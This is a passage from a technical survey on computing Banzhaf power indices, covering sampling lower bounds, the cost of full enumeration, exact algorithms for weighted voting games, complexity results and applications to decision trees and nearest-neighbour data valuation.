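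Each evaluation of a coalition with i reveals one toss, and an evaluation without i reveals nothing. All tosses are independent, so it makes no difference which coalitions the algorithm picks, or whether it lets earlier answers guide it. After T tosses the expected numbers of heads under the two coins differ by 2εT, while chance moves the actual number by about √T/2. The difference stands out only when T is of order 1/ε². The best possible test is to guess the coin that favours the majority of the tosses, and its error probability falls to δ at about

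T = z² / (4ε²),

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds, in one direction, with probability δ. For ε = δ = 0.025, z is 1.96 and T is 1,537.

The task is harder when coin tosses determine both halves of the game. Suppose each coalition with i wins with probability 1/2 + ε/2 and each coalition without i wins with probability 1/2 − ε/2, or with these probabilities swapped. The value of i is about ε in the first case and −ε in the second, but each toss is only half as biased as before, so the algorithm needs four times as many evaluations, z²/ε².

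The argument requires 2^m to be much larger than 1/ε². With ten players, there are only 512 tosses for the coalitions containing i, and their share of heads typically differs from the coin's probability by about 0.022, nearly as much as ε = 0.025. An algorithm could also evaluate all 1,024 coalitions. With 30 players, the share typically differs by about 0.00002, and the bound applies.

Canetti, Even and Goldreich (1994), in *Lower Bounds for Sampling Algorithms for Estimating the Average*, published the result for an arbitrary function f that assigns 0 or 1 to each string of n bits. Setting v(S) = 0 and v(S with i) = f(S), with n = m − 1, turns any estimator of the Banzhaf value into an estimator of the average of f, so their bound carries over directly. Instead of independent tosses, they draw f at random from all functions whose average is exactly 1/2 + ε, or exactly 1/2 − ε. For ε up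 to 1/8 and δ up to 1/6, they prove that an algorithm needs at least

ln(1 / (8e√π δ)) / (4ε²)

evaluations, unless it uses more than about a quarter of 2^(n/2). The bound covers adaptive algorithms, and a corollary extends it to those that decide along the way when to stop.

The published bound has the right order, (1/ε²) log(1/δ), but its constant is poor at ordinary confidence levels. The table compares the bounds for one player at ε = 0.025, in games that have worths of 0 or 1 and need not be monotone.

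| Bound | δ = 0.025 | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, *Data Banzhaf* | 19 | 20 |
| Lower, Canetti and colleagues | 15 | 4,066 |
| Lower, coins for coalitions with i | 1,537 | about 9,000 |
| Lower, coins for all coalitions | 6,147 | about 36,000 |
| Upper, plain reuse with 1/2 subtracted from v | 14,023 | 46,428 |

For general games, the plain reuse estimator needs at most 2.3 times as many evaluations as the best possible estimator at the usual confidence level, and at most 1.3 times as many at very high confidence. The gap between the upper and lower bounds came from the lower bound of order 1/ε, which was loose.

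The ln m factor in the guarantee for all players at once is also unavoidable in general games. Suppose that coalitions containing one unknown player j win with probability 1/2 + ε and the others win with probability 1/2 − ε, so that j has a value of 2ε and everyone else has a value near 0. Estimates with errors below ε would identify j. Identifying one player out of m takes ln m nats of information, and each evaluation provides at most about 2ε² nats, so any estimator needs on the order of (ln m)/ε² evaluations.

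Two coins that land heads with probabilities β(1 + r) and β(1 − r) give the matching result for relative error. Telling them apart takes on the order of 1/(βr²) tosses when β is small. In a game without any known structure, every sampling method therefore needs huge samples when swings are rare, and only full enumeration avoids this.

### Monotone games

The coin game is not monotone, because adding a member can turn a winning coalition into a losing one. In a monotone game, the coins can be independent only if no coalition with a coin contains another. The coalitions in Bachrach and colleagues' construction meet this condition, but they make up only a share w ≈ 0.8/√m of the total. Player i's value is therefore w times the fraction of heads, and the algorithm needs to estimate that fraction only to within ε/w, so the lower bound drops to order 1/(mε²).

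The loss is smaller if only a few players matter. Ron, Rubinfeld and colleagues (2011), in *Approximating the influence of a monotone Boolean function in O(√n) query complexity*, hide the differences between games in one layer of a small voting game among about 2 log m players. The same method works here if we apply the coin rule to ℓ of the other players and give the rest no power. The layer's share is then 0.8/√ℓ, and ℓ only has to be large enough to provide many more coins than evaluations, which takes slightly more than 2 log₂(1/ε) players. The resulting bound is of order 1/(ε² log(1/ε)).

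With enough players, the logarithmic factor disappears. Suppose the players other than i are divided into 2^k groups of k. A coalition loses if it contains no complete group and wins if it contains two or more. If it contains exactly one, it loses without i, and with i it wins only if that group's coin landed heads. Adding members never turns a win into a loss, so the game is monotone. A random coalition contains exactly one complete group with probability about 0.37, so i's value is about 0.37 times the share of heads. Each evaluation reveals at most one coin, so if there are far more than 1/ε² groups, any estimator needs on the order of 1/ε² evaluations. The constant is smaller, and at ε = δ = 0.025 the bound is about 208 instead of 1,537.

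The exponent agrees with the result for continuous variables. According to Hinrichs and colleagues, the best possible error of a randomized method for averaging monotone functions of d variables is of order T^(−1/2−1/d), which approaches 1/√T as d grows.

### What knowledge of the game can change

All of these proofs rely on games in which most evaluations reveal nothing about the values of other coalitions. Li and colleagues note that the worst cases for estimators are often functions with only two extreme values. Bachrach and colleagues explicitly exclude games with a short description, such as a list of weights.

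At the other extreme, a game known to be additive has only m + 1 unknowns, the worth of the empty coalition and each player's contribution, so m + 1 evaluations can give every value exactly. Liu and colleagues point out that even when the empty coalition is known to be worth zero, an algorithm needs at least m evaluations with linearly independent rows.

Knowing the type of game can also change the exponent of ε. Suppose a game is known to be a weighted voting game, but its weights and quota are unknown. An algorithm can evaluate random coalitions, then use linear programming to find weights and a quota that reproduce all the observed values. By a standard result in learning theory, on the order of (m/ε) log(1/ε) coalitions are enough for the fitted game to agree with the real one on all but a share ε/2 of coalitions, with high probability. Each disagreement changes a player's Banzhaf value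 by at most 1/2^(m−1), so every value computed from the fitted game is within ε of the true value. For ε well below 1/m, this takes fewer evaluations than plain sampling, which needs on the order of 1/ε².

Monotonicity alone helps much less. *The Difficulty of Monte Carlo Approximation of Multivariate Monotone Functions* (2018) shows that learning a whole monotone function remains intractable even with random evaluations, so no general-purpose surrogate for monotone games can be built from few evaluations. Monotonicity does help in estimating the sum of all the players' Banzhaf values, the divisor in the normalized index. Ron and colleagues start from a random coalition, remove randomly chosen members one at a time, and evaluate only the first and last coalitions. In a monotone simple game, the worth can change at most once during these removals, so comparing the two evaluations shows whether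 any removal changed it.

In a monotone simple game with m players, sampling single marginal contributions takes on the order of m/B evaluations to estimate B, the sum of the Banzhaf values, to a fixed relative error. "Approximating the Influence of a Monotone Boolean Function in O(√n) Query Complexity" lowers this to order √m log m / B by using random walks through the coalitions, and proves that no algorithm can do much better. The saving is theoretical for now, because with the constants in the proof, a million players and a relative error of 40%, each walk is about one step long, which is no better than checking single marginal contributions.

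## What full enumeration costs and when sampling becomes cheaper

If nothing is known about a game, computing exact Banzhaf values requires evaluating all 2^m coalitions. In a small game this can take less work than a good estimate. A game with 12 players has 4,096 coalitions, while the sample size given by Hoeffding's inequality requires up to 7,012 evaluations to estimate a single player's value within 0.025 with 97.5% confidence.

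### One pass for all players

Applying the definition to one player takes 2^m evaluations, because the formula pairs each of the 2^(m−1) coalitions without the player with the same coalition including the player. Doing this separately for every player would repeat the same evaluations m times. One pass is enough, because v(S) enters player i's sum exactly once, with a plus sign if i is in S and a minus sign if not:

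1. Set up m running totals, one for each player, all starting at 0.
2. Go through the 2^m coalitions. For each coalition S, evaluate v(S), add it to the total of every player in S, and subtract it from the total of every player outside S.
3. Divide each total by 2^(m−1). The results are the exact Banzhaf values.

This takes 2^m evaluations and m × 2^m additions, but the program stores only m totals. Leech (2002), in *Computation of power indices*, lists low memory use among the method's advantages, along with simplicity and generality. The same loop works for any characteristic function, since only the line that computes v(S) changes.

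In a simple game, losing coalitions add nothing, so the program can skip them. *Voting in the European Union* shows that if ω coalitions win and ω_i of them contain player i, then i has 2ω_i − ω swings. In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], seven coalitions win and six of them contain A, so A has 12 − 7 = 5 swings. For games with other payoffs, the program can store all the worths in a table and handle one player at a time. It computes the last player's total, then adds the worths of each pair of coalitions that differ only in that player, which leaves a table half as long for the other m − 1 players. Repeating this takes about 3 × 2^m additions, a tenth as many as direct enumeration for 30 players, but the table needs memory for 2^m numbers.

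In a weighted voting game, most of the work lies in adding up the weights of each coalition. A Gray code, an ordering in which each coalition differs from the previous one by a single player, reduces this to one addition or subtraction per coalition. For players A, B and C with weights 4, 3 and 2, the order could be:

| Coalition | ∅ | A | A, B | B | B, C | A, B, C | A, C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
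| Weight | 0 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

A joins or leaves at every second step, B at every fourth, C at every eighth, and so on for more players. Leech calls such a route a Hamilton walk because it visits each corner of an m-dimensional cube once. His program follows one but, as he describes it, still adds up all the weights again at every corner.

Listing orderings takes far more work than listing coalitions. Thirteen players form 8,192 coalitions but 13!, or about 6.2 billion, orderings. Bachrach and colleagues accordingly describe direct computation of the Shapley–Shubik index as even harder than that of the Banzhaf index. But a program can avoid listing the orderings, because player i's marginal contribution depends on which players come before it, not on their order. Leech's loop therefore visits each coalition once and adds s!(m − s − 1)!/m! to i's Shapley–Shubik index whenever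 i is a swing for a coalition of s other players. Exact Shapley values thus take the same 2^m evaluations as exact Banzhaf values.

### Running times

The time for a full pass depends on the number of players and on how long one evaluation takes.

| Players | Coalitions | 1 microsecond each | 1 millisecond each | 1 second each | 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
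| 15 | 32,768 | 0.03 seconds | 33 seconds | 9 hours | 23 days |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days | 2 years |
| 25 | 33.6 million | 34 seconds | 9 hours | 1 year | 64 years |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes | 12 days | 34 years | 2,000 years |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 35 years | 35,000 years | 2 million years |
| 50 | 1.1 quadrillion | 36 years | 36,000 years | 36 million years | 2 billion years |

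Checking a coalition in a voting game takes a microsecond or less. Running a trained model takes longer, and training one can take minutes or more. Liu and colleagues enumerated all the feature subsets of neural networks with up to 20 features. They averaged the model's output over 50 baseline points for each subset, so the largest game took 52 million model runs for every prediction they explained. Wang and Jia had to train a model for each coalition, so they computed exact values for only ten training examples.

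Enumeration is easy to divide among processors. Each processor takes the coalitions with a particular choice of the first few players and keeps its own totals, which the program adds up at the end. But doubling the speed allows only one more player in the same time, so a speed-up by a factor of c allows log2(c) more players. A 64-core processor allows six more, and a thousand machines allow about ten more. If each evaluation takes a minute, one machine can enumerate a ten-player game in about 17 hours, and a thousand machines can enumerate a 20-player game in about the same time.

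Faster code runs into the same limit. The North Carolina program that sampled the Electoral College drew 2^32 coalitions in about 25 hours. Enumerating all 2^51 at that speed would take about 1,500 years. A Gray-code program that handled a coalition in five nanoseconds would take 130 days, or two days on 64 cores. Leech judged in 2002 that enumeration was not at all feasible for the Electoral College. It is now feasible but wasteful, because much faster exact methods exist for games of this type.

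### The crossover in number of evaluations

Suppose a user wants to estimate one player's Banzhaf value in a monotone simple game to within ε = 0.01, with an error probability of at most δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this with 18,445 draws, or 36,890 evaluations. Full enumeration takes 32,768 evaluations for 15 players and 65,536 for 16, so sampling needs fewer evaluations from 16 players on.

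Enumeration takes the same number of evaluations for every player's value as for one player's, but sampling takes more. Sampling separately for each of 20 players takes 1.34 million evaluations, more than the 1.05 million needed for enumeration. For 21 players, it takes 1.41 million, fewer than the 2.10 million needed for enumeration.

Reusing each coalition for all players lowers the crossover to 17 players, who form 131,072 coalitions. By the normal approximation, the group-means estimator needs about 88,000 evaluations in the worst case, when half of all coalitions win. The plain reuse estimator with 1/2 subtracted from v needs 130,442 evaluations for a strict guarantee, slightly fewer than full enumeration.

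The next table gives the smallest number of players for which sampling takes fewer evaluations than enumeration, using the guaranteed sample sizes with δ = 0.05.

| ε | One player | All players, separate sampling | All players, reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
| 0.025 | 13 | 18 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 21 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 28 | 24 |
| 0.0001 | 29 | 35 | 31 |

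Halving ε moves the crossover up by about two players. When estimating one player's value at ε = 0.01, reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million moves the crossover from 16 players to 18.

Estimating a Banzhaf value β with a relative standard error of r takes (1 − β)/(βr²) draws, while full enumeration checks all 2^(m−1) coalitions of the other players. Sampling therefore checks fewer coalitions only if the player has more than (1 − β)/r² swings. For small β, this threshold is about 10,000 swings for an error of 1% and 100 for an error of 10%. In a majority vote with 15 voters, each voter has 3,432 swings, so enumeration checks fewer coalitions at the 1% level. With 17 voters, each has 12,870 swings, and sampling checks fewer. In a unanimity game of any size, every player has a single swing, so enumeration always checks fewer.

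When each evaluation is fast, a user may prefer exact values even if sampling needs far fewer of them. With 30 voters, enumeration takes about 29,000 times as many evaluations as estimating one player's Banzhaf value to within 0.01, but at a microsecond each it still finishes in 18 minutes. Enumeration also takes less time per coalition, since a Gray code changes the sum by one weight at a time, while a random coalition needs m − 1 coin tosses and a fresh sum.

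When evaluations are slow, both methods may take too long to reach the desired accuracy. At one minute each, 36,890 evaluations take 26 days. In a week, a user can make 10,080 evaluations, enough for exact values with 13 players. With 14 players, the guaranteed error after a week of sampling with sample reuse is 0.035, which may be larger than most of the values. The guarantee is conservative, as in other games, and regression may do much better, but a user whose game is just above the limit should consider whether one or two players could be merged or left out.

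### Sampling without replacement

Independent draws can pick the same coalition twice, which is why sampling can take more evaluations than the full list. Drawing without replacement avoids this. Let N = 2^(m−1) be the number of coalitions that player i can join. If k of them are sampled without repeats, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(X_i) / k) × (N − k) / (N − 1).

The second factor is close to 1 when k is a small share of N, and it falls to 0 at k = N, where the estimate is exact. Hoeffding proved in his 1963 paper that his inequality also holds for draws without replacement, so the earlier sample sizes remain valid.

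The same formula shows how many draws the user saves. If k independent draws give the desired accuracy, about k / (1 + (k − 1)/N) draws without replacement give the same. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and a Banzhaf value near 1/2, the normal approximation requires 9,604 independent draws. Without replacement, the number depends on the size of the game:

| Players | Coalitions of the others | Draws without replacement | Share of the list |
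|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 486 | 95% |
| 12 | 2,048 | 1,688 | 82% |
| 16 | 32,768 | 7,427 | 23% |
| 20 | 524,288 | 9,431 | 2% |

With ten or twelve players, there is little reason not to evaluate every coalition. But with twenty, random draws repeat a coalition so rarely that sampling without replacement has little benefit.

With sample reuse, drawing T coalitions without replacement from all 2^m multiplies the variance by about 1 − T/2^m compared with drawing them with replacement. A program can do this by recording the coalitions it has evaluated and drawing again whenever one repeats. The user can stop once the estimates look good enough, and the values become exact if the program evaluates every coalition.

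Storing the results also reduces the number of evaluations in separate sampling, because different players' draws often use the same coalitions. The total never exceeds 2^m. In a simple game, storage takes two bits per coalition, one for whether it has been evaluated and one for the result, or about 270 megabytes for 30 players. Reusing results is valid only if v is deterministic, because repeating a noisy evaluation gives new information.

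Published comparisons include small games of this kind. Liu and colleagues gave each estimator 20 evaluations per player, or 160 for their eight-feature game, which has only 256 coalitions. Another 96 evaluations would have been enough to compute every value exactly. Kernel Banzhaf also repeats about a quarter of its evaluations on this game, because it draws complementary pairs with replacement, and 80 draws from 128 possible pairs contain about 60 different pairs on average. The estimators' accuracy on this game is weak evidence of their usefulness, because nobody needs an estimator for a game this small.

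Liu and colleagues also tested Kernel Banzhaf without replacement. They found almost no difference until the budget reached 2^m, when the error dropped sharply because the method had evaluated every coalition. They suspect that avoiding repeats does not help because the method samples coalitions uniformly, but the variance formula applies to uniform sampling and predicts a squared error about 60% lower than with replacement at 160 of 256 coalitions. That gain is easy to miss beside the drop at 256. In their 14-feature game, 280 evaluations cover only 1.7% of the coalitions, so the formula predicts almost no gain.

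### Enumerating real voting bodies

Political scientists usually use full enumeration for games with fewer than about 30 players. Leech reports that enumeration is practical for qualified majority voting in the Council of the European Union with up to 27 members, and that Felsenthal and Machover used it for this in 2001. *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* (Leech, 2002) gives a general limit of about 30 players. At one microsecond per coalition, enumeration takes just over two minutes for 27 members and about four and a half minutes for 28.

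With 28 members, the Council had 268,435,456 possible coalitions. Using exact populations, *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council* (2015) counts 30,340,718 winning and 238,094,738 losing coalitions, so about 11% could pass a proposal. According to the paper, researchers often round populations to the nearest thousand to simplify the computation, which means they analyse a slightly different rule. Enumeration doesn't need rounding, because a computer adds large whole numbers as quickly as small ones.

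It also handles awkward clauses in the rules. A blocking minority in the Council must have at least four members, so 24 of the 27 states can pass a proposal even if they have less than 65% of the population. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, find that this clause changes the result for only 21 coalitions. A random sample of 36,890 coalitions would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Leaving the clause out, as Petróczy and Csató do, changes a state's Banzhaf value by at most 21/2^26, or about three in ten million.

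Enumeration becomes more attractive when a researcher wants to compare many rules. Petróczy and Csató computed Shapley–Shubik indices for 300 rules, combining 30 population thresholds with 10 thresholds for the number of states, using a software package that computes exact values. A single enumeration could also cover all 300, because a coalition's size and population do not depend on the thresholds. The program would sort the 134 million coalitions into classes by size and population share, count how many in each class contain each country, and add up the counts for the classes that win under each rule.

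In a monotone simple game, a program can often skip large parts of the list. Matsui and Matsui's method goes through the players from heaviest to lightest, branches on whether each is in the coalition, and ends a branch as soon as the remaining players cannot change the result. In the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], A and B together have 7 votes, so all four coalitions that contain both of them win. If A and B are both out, C and D have only 3 votes, so all four of those coalitions lose. Seven such blocks cover all 16 coalitions. A winning block of b coalitions adds b to the number of winning coalitions counted for each player already in, and b/2 to the number for each undecided player.

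The number of steps is at most m times the number of minimal winning coalitions, those that lose if any member leaves. The 28-member Council has 8,248,125 of them, 3% of all its coalitions. *Determining the dimension of the EU Council voting rule* (2026) uses these and the 7,179,233 maximal losing coalitions, which would win if anyone joined, instead of listing every coalition. This shortcut is not enough for the Electoral College, whose roughly 51 trillion minimal winning coalitions are only 2% of the total but would still take more than a year and a half to list at a microsecond each.

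For each body, the table lists how long a full pass would take at one microsecond per coalition and which exact methods researchers have used.

| Voting body | Members | Coalitions | Full enumeration | Published exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of the EU | 27 | 134 million | 2 minutes | enumeration |
| Council with six Western Balkan countries | 33 | 8.6 billion | 2.4 hours | binary decision diagrams |
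| Council with Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia as well | 36 | 69 billion | 19 hours | binary decision diagrams |
| US Electoral College | 51 | 2.3 quadrillion | 71 years | dynamic programming, a few minutes |
| IMF Board of Governors | 188 | 4 × 10^56 | 10^43 years | dynamic programming, under 3 seconds |

Kovács and colleagues could have enumerated both enlarged Councils in less than a day, but chose a faster method that stores the voting rule as a compact diagram. Enumeration is impossible on any hardware for the Board of Governors of the International Monetary Fund. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, computed exact Banzhaf values for all 188 members on an ordinary processor by counting the coalitions at each total weight without listing them.

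## Games whose structure gives exact values without enumeration

Kurz's method for the IMF needs only the number of coalitions at each total weight, because player i, with weight w_i, swings a coalition of the other players exactly when that coalition's total weight is at least q − w_i and less than the quota q.

### Counting coalitions by weight

The method uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by building a table of answers to smaller ones. The table stores the number of coalitions with each total weight from 0 to q − 1. Before any player is considered, the only coalition is the empty one, with weight 0. Each coalition can then either leave out or include the next player, of weight w, so the new count for a total t is the old count for t plus the old count for t − w.

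For player A in the game [6; 4, 3, 2, 1], the program adds B, C and D in turn.

| Total weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No players | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After B (weight 3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After C (weight 2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After D (weight 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A has weight 4, so its swings are the coalitions with totals from 2 to 5. There are 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5 of them, so its Banzhaf value is 5/8.

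Mathematicians write the same calculation as a product of polynomials, called a generating function:

(1 + x³)(1 + x²)(1 + x) = 1 + x + x² + 2x³ + x⁴ + x⁵ + x⁶.

Taking x³ from the first factor means including B, and taking 1 means leaving B out. The coefficient of x^t is then the number of coalitions with total t.

Building one player's table takes about mq additions, so building a new table for each player would take about m²q. Uno (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, reduced the total for all players to the order of mq. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, reduced it further, to the order of m + q log q, by multiplying the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform.

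Their method reads every player's swings from a single table that includes all the players. Let G(t) be the number of coalitions with total weight at most t. Each of these either leaves out player i or consists of i and others with a total of at most t − w_i. Applying this rule repeatedly gives i's number of swings as

G(q − 1) − 2G(q − 1 − w_i) + 2G(q − 1 − 2w_i) − …,

where the sum stops once the total in brackets falls below 0. In the four-player game, G(0) to G(5) are 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. A has 9 − 2 × 2 = 5 swings, B has 9 − 2 × 3 = 3, C has 9 − 2 × 5 + 2 × 2 = 3, and D has 9 − 14 + 10 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 1.

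For the Electoral College, with 51 players and a quota of 270, this gives every state's exact value in fewer than 15,000 additions, even without the Fourier transform. Estimating a single state's value to within 0.025 by sampling requires 3,506 coalitions, whose weights take about 88,000 additions to sum.

The same kind of table can prove that a player has no power, which no feasible random sample can do. Matsui and Matsui sort the players by weight and find the largest losing total that the players heavier than j can reach. Player j is a null player exactly when this total, plus the weights of j and everyone lighter, is below the quota. In the 1958 Council of Ministers, the largest losing total without Luxembourg is 10, and Luxembourg's vote brings it to 11, one short of the quota.

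### Large weights and meet-in-the-middle

The table grows in proportion to the weights, so adding three digits to every weight makes it a thousand times longer. A method that scales with the size of its input numbers rather than their number of digits is called pseudo-polynomial. Fractional weights cause the same problem, because the user first has to multiply them by a common denominator.

A weighted voting game with quota q and total weight W has the same Banzhaf values as the game with quota W − q + 1, so a rule that needs 85% of the votes takes a table covering only 15% of them. But this saves little in the Council of the European Union, whose member states have about 450 million people in total. With exact populations, a table for the 65% condition alone needs about 290 million entries, or 160 million with the lower quota, which is still more than the 134 million coalitions. The condition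 on the number of states adds a second dimension to the table. *Banzhaf index for multiple voting systems* (Monroy and Fernández, 2013) extends generating functions to rules with several criteria and applies them to the European Union.

When the weights are large but the players are few, a method called meet-in-the-middle is better. Klinz and Woeginger (2005), in *Faster algorithms for computing power indices in weighted voting games*, applied it to power indices. To count the swings of player i:

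1. Split the other players into two halves.
2. List the total weight of every coalition within each half, and sort both lists.
3. For each total a in the first list, count the totals b in the second list for which a + b is at least q − w_i and less than q.

For player A in the example, the first half could be B, with totals 0 and 3, and the second half C and D, with totals 0, 1, 2 and 3. The two totals must add up to a number from 2 to 5, so 0 from the first half can be combined with 2 or 3 from the second, and 3 with 0, 1 or 2, which again makes five swings.

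Since the lists are sorted, the third step takes a single sweep through both. The work grows as 2^(m/2) instead of 2^m, apart from factors of m, so this method can handle about twice as many players as enumeration. Computing the value for one state in the Electoral College takes two lists of 34 million totals, while enumeration would have to check the 1.1 quadrillion coalitions of the other 50 states. The weights can be any numbers. Memory is the main limit, because 60 players need two lists of about a billion totals each.

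Dynamic programming is faster than meet-in-the-middle when the quota q is well below 2^(m/2) and slower when q is well above it. *Generating functions partitioning algorithm for computing power indices in weighted voting games* (Meglicki, 2010) combines the two into one algorithm whose running time is at most on the order of the smaller of m × 2^(m/2) and mq.

### Why no method is fast for every weighted voting game

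A fast method that works for all weights would settle a famous open question in computer science. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. #P is the corresponding class of problems of counting such proofs. Deciding whether a player has any power is in NP, because a single swing proves it. Counting the player's swings, and hence computing the Banzhaf value, is in #P.

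Both problems are among the hardest in their class. Michael Garey and David Johnson listed the first as NP-complete in their 1979 textbook, without a proof. Prasad and Kelly proved it in *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games* (1990), and also showed that computing the Banzhaf value is #P-complete. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing the Shapley–Shubik index is #P-complete, and Matsui and Matsui note that a similar proof covers the Banzhaf value.

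Matsui and Matsui also give a short proof of the first result. It starts from the partition problem, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let the numbers sum to M, and assume M is even, since otherwise no such split exists. Each number becomes the weight of a player, one more player has weight 1, and the quota is M/2 + 1. The extra player then has a swing exactly when some of the numbers add up to M/2. For the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, the game is [6; 4, 3, 2, 1, 1]. Since 4 + 1 = 3 + 2 = 5, the last player has two swings and a value of 1/8.

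Deciding whether two players differ in power is also NP-complete, but checking whether all players have equal power is easy. They do exactly when, for some number s, the s lightest players win together and the s − 1 heaviest do not. In Leech's example of a company with shareholdings of 49%, 49% and 2%, the two lightest shareholders have a majority and the heaviest alone does not, so all three have the same power.

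These hardness results concern games whose weights have many digits, because dynamic programming is fast for the others. They assume that P and NP are different, as is widely believed, and hold even when the algorithm is given every weight and can evaluate any coalition almost instantly. The lower bounds on the number of evaluations instead apply to algorithms that start with no information about the game.

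They also limit what sampling can achieve. Suppose a randomized scheme estimates β_i to within a factor of 1 ± r with probability at least 1 − δ, in time polynomial in the input length, 1/r and ln(1/δ). With r = 1/2, an estimate within this factor is 0 if β_i is 0 and positive if β_i is positive. The scheme would therefore correctly decide whether the player has any power, with probability at least 1 − δ.

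Such a scheme could err in both directions, but a program can use it in a way that rules out one kind of error. The program uses the scheme to test whether a swing exists that includes the first of the other players, fixes that player in or out accordingly, and continues with the next, so each test is on a smaller weighted voting game. It then checks whether the resulting coalition is a swing, so it never reports power that a player doesn't have. Problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with this one-sided error form the class RP. The scheme can therefore exist only if NP = RP, which few computer scientists believe.

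For deterministic algorithms, Kakimura and Terai recall the corresponding result for the Shapley–Shubik index, that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it within a constant factor unless P = NP. Plain sampling, however, estimates any value to within an additive error of ε using a number of draws that doesn't depend on the weights. An estimate of 0 ± 0.01 is therefore easy to obtain even when it is intractable to prove that the value is not exactly 0.

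### Sums of unanimity games and decision trees

Banzhaf values are linear, so a user can find the exact values of a game that is a sum of a few simple parts by computing each part's values and adding them.

In the unanimity game for a group T, a coalition wins exactly when it contains every member of T. Each member of T has a Banzhaf value of 2^(1−|T|), and every other player has 0. Every game in which the empty coalition is worth 0 is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and its Banzhaf values are the same weighted sum of theirs. The four-player game, for example, is the sum of the unanimity games for {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}, minus those for {A, B, C} and {A, B, C, D}. A's value is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 = 5/8.

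The method is fast only if the sum has few terms, and a majority vote with many voters has exponentially many. Ryzák and Kroupa study a game on a network in which players rate each other. Part of a coalition's worth is the sum, over its members, of the lowest rating each receives from anyone outside the coalition. A player i rated 0.2 by X and 0.6 by Y contributes three terms, 0.2 for {i}, 0.4 for {i, X} and −0.6 for {i, X, Y}. These terms add 0.2 + 0.4/2 − 0.6/4 = 0.25 to i's Banzhaf value. The number of terms grows only with the number of ratings, so exact values can be computed in polynomial time.

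For feature attribution, where features outside the coalition take baseline values, a decision tree is also a sum of simple games, one for each leaf. Thies and colleagues describe each leaf by two sets of features, R and L. A coalition reaches the leaf if it contains every feature in R and none in L. In the Banzhaf case of their general formula, a leaf with output c and d features in R and L together adds c/2^(d−1) to the value of each feature in R and subtracts it from that of each feature in L.

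Suppose a tree outputs 10 if income is outside the coalition, 50 if income is in and debt is out, and 30 if both are in. Income's Banzhaf value is −10/1 + 50/2 + 30/2 = 30. The definition gives the same result, because adding income raises the output by 40 without debt and by 20 with it, an average of 30.

For one feature, this takes one pass over the leaves, and the result for a forest is the sum of the results for its trees. The method also gives the exact values of the tree surrogates used to reduce the variance of estimates. It works only on the tree's raw output, because the game is no longer a sum over leaves if v is the model's accuracy or a probability computed from the summed output of many trees.

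### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

When the players are training examples, no comparable shortcut is known for most models. An exception is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a test point's label by a weighted vote of the K closest examples. It needs no training, and most examples in a coalition don't affect the vote.

Zhang and colleagues use a reduction from weighted voting games to prove that the problem is still #P-hard in general. Each voter becomes a correctly labelled example weighted by the voter's number of votes. One incorrectly labelled example has weight q − 1, and K is large enough for every example to vote. When the incorrect example is present, the classifier is right exactly when the other votes reach q. The proof does not account for one extra swing, which occurs when a voter's example joins the empty coalition, but subtracting it gives the correct count.

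Their exact algorithm is a dynamic program over the examples, sorted by distance from the test point. To value example i, it counts the coalitions of the other examples by the total vote of their K nearest members and by which member is the K-th nearest. Examples farther away than this member have no vote, so each can be in or out of the coalition, which doubles the count. Adding i changes the total vote by i's weight and, if i is close enough, removes the vote of the K-th nearest member. The program then adds up the counts where this changes the prediction.

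Computing all the values takes on the order of WKm² steps, where W is the largest possible total vote and m is the number of examples, so the time is quadratic in m. If all votes have equal weight, the examples can share their tables and the time falls to order mK², which is linear in m. Both figures are for one test point, and the user averages the values over a test set.

Zhang and colleagues timed these programs with K = 5, one test point and a limit of ten hours. Brute force did not finish for 30 examples. The quadratic algorithm finished for 10,000 examples and the linear one for a million, while the exact algorithms for the corresponding Shapley values did not finish for 10,000. The weighted algorithm rounds the weights to 128 levels to keep W small, so its values are exact only for the rounded weights. In their tests, using more levels hardly changed the values.

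Sampling can also be sped up by drawing one coalition, keeping its K + 1 nearest members and computing every example's marginal contribution from them, which takes on the order of m log K steps. With 10,000 examples and weighted votes, this was 25 times faster than the exact algorithm, and the largest error for any example was about 0.02 times the largest exact value. The sign and rank of examples worth less than a fiftieth of the top value are therefore uncertain. For unweighted votes, sampling was not faster than the exact algorithm.

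A second sampler, based on random orderings, was slower and less stable. Orderings produce every coalition size equally often, so the program has to reweight the contributions to match coalitions drawn by coin tosses. With 10,000 examples, contributions to coalitions near the middle size get a weight of about 80, but most of the sampled contributions are wasted because coalitions smaller than 4,800 or larger than 5,200 get almost no weight.

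The exact methods do not extend to nearest-neighbour regression, because the prediction is a weighted average and dividing by the total weight breaks the counting scheme.

### Replacing the other voters with a normal distribution

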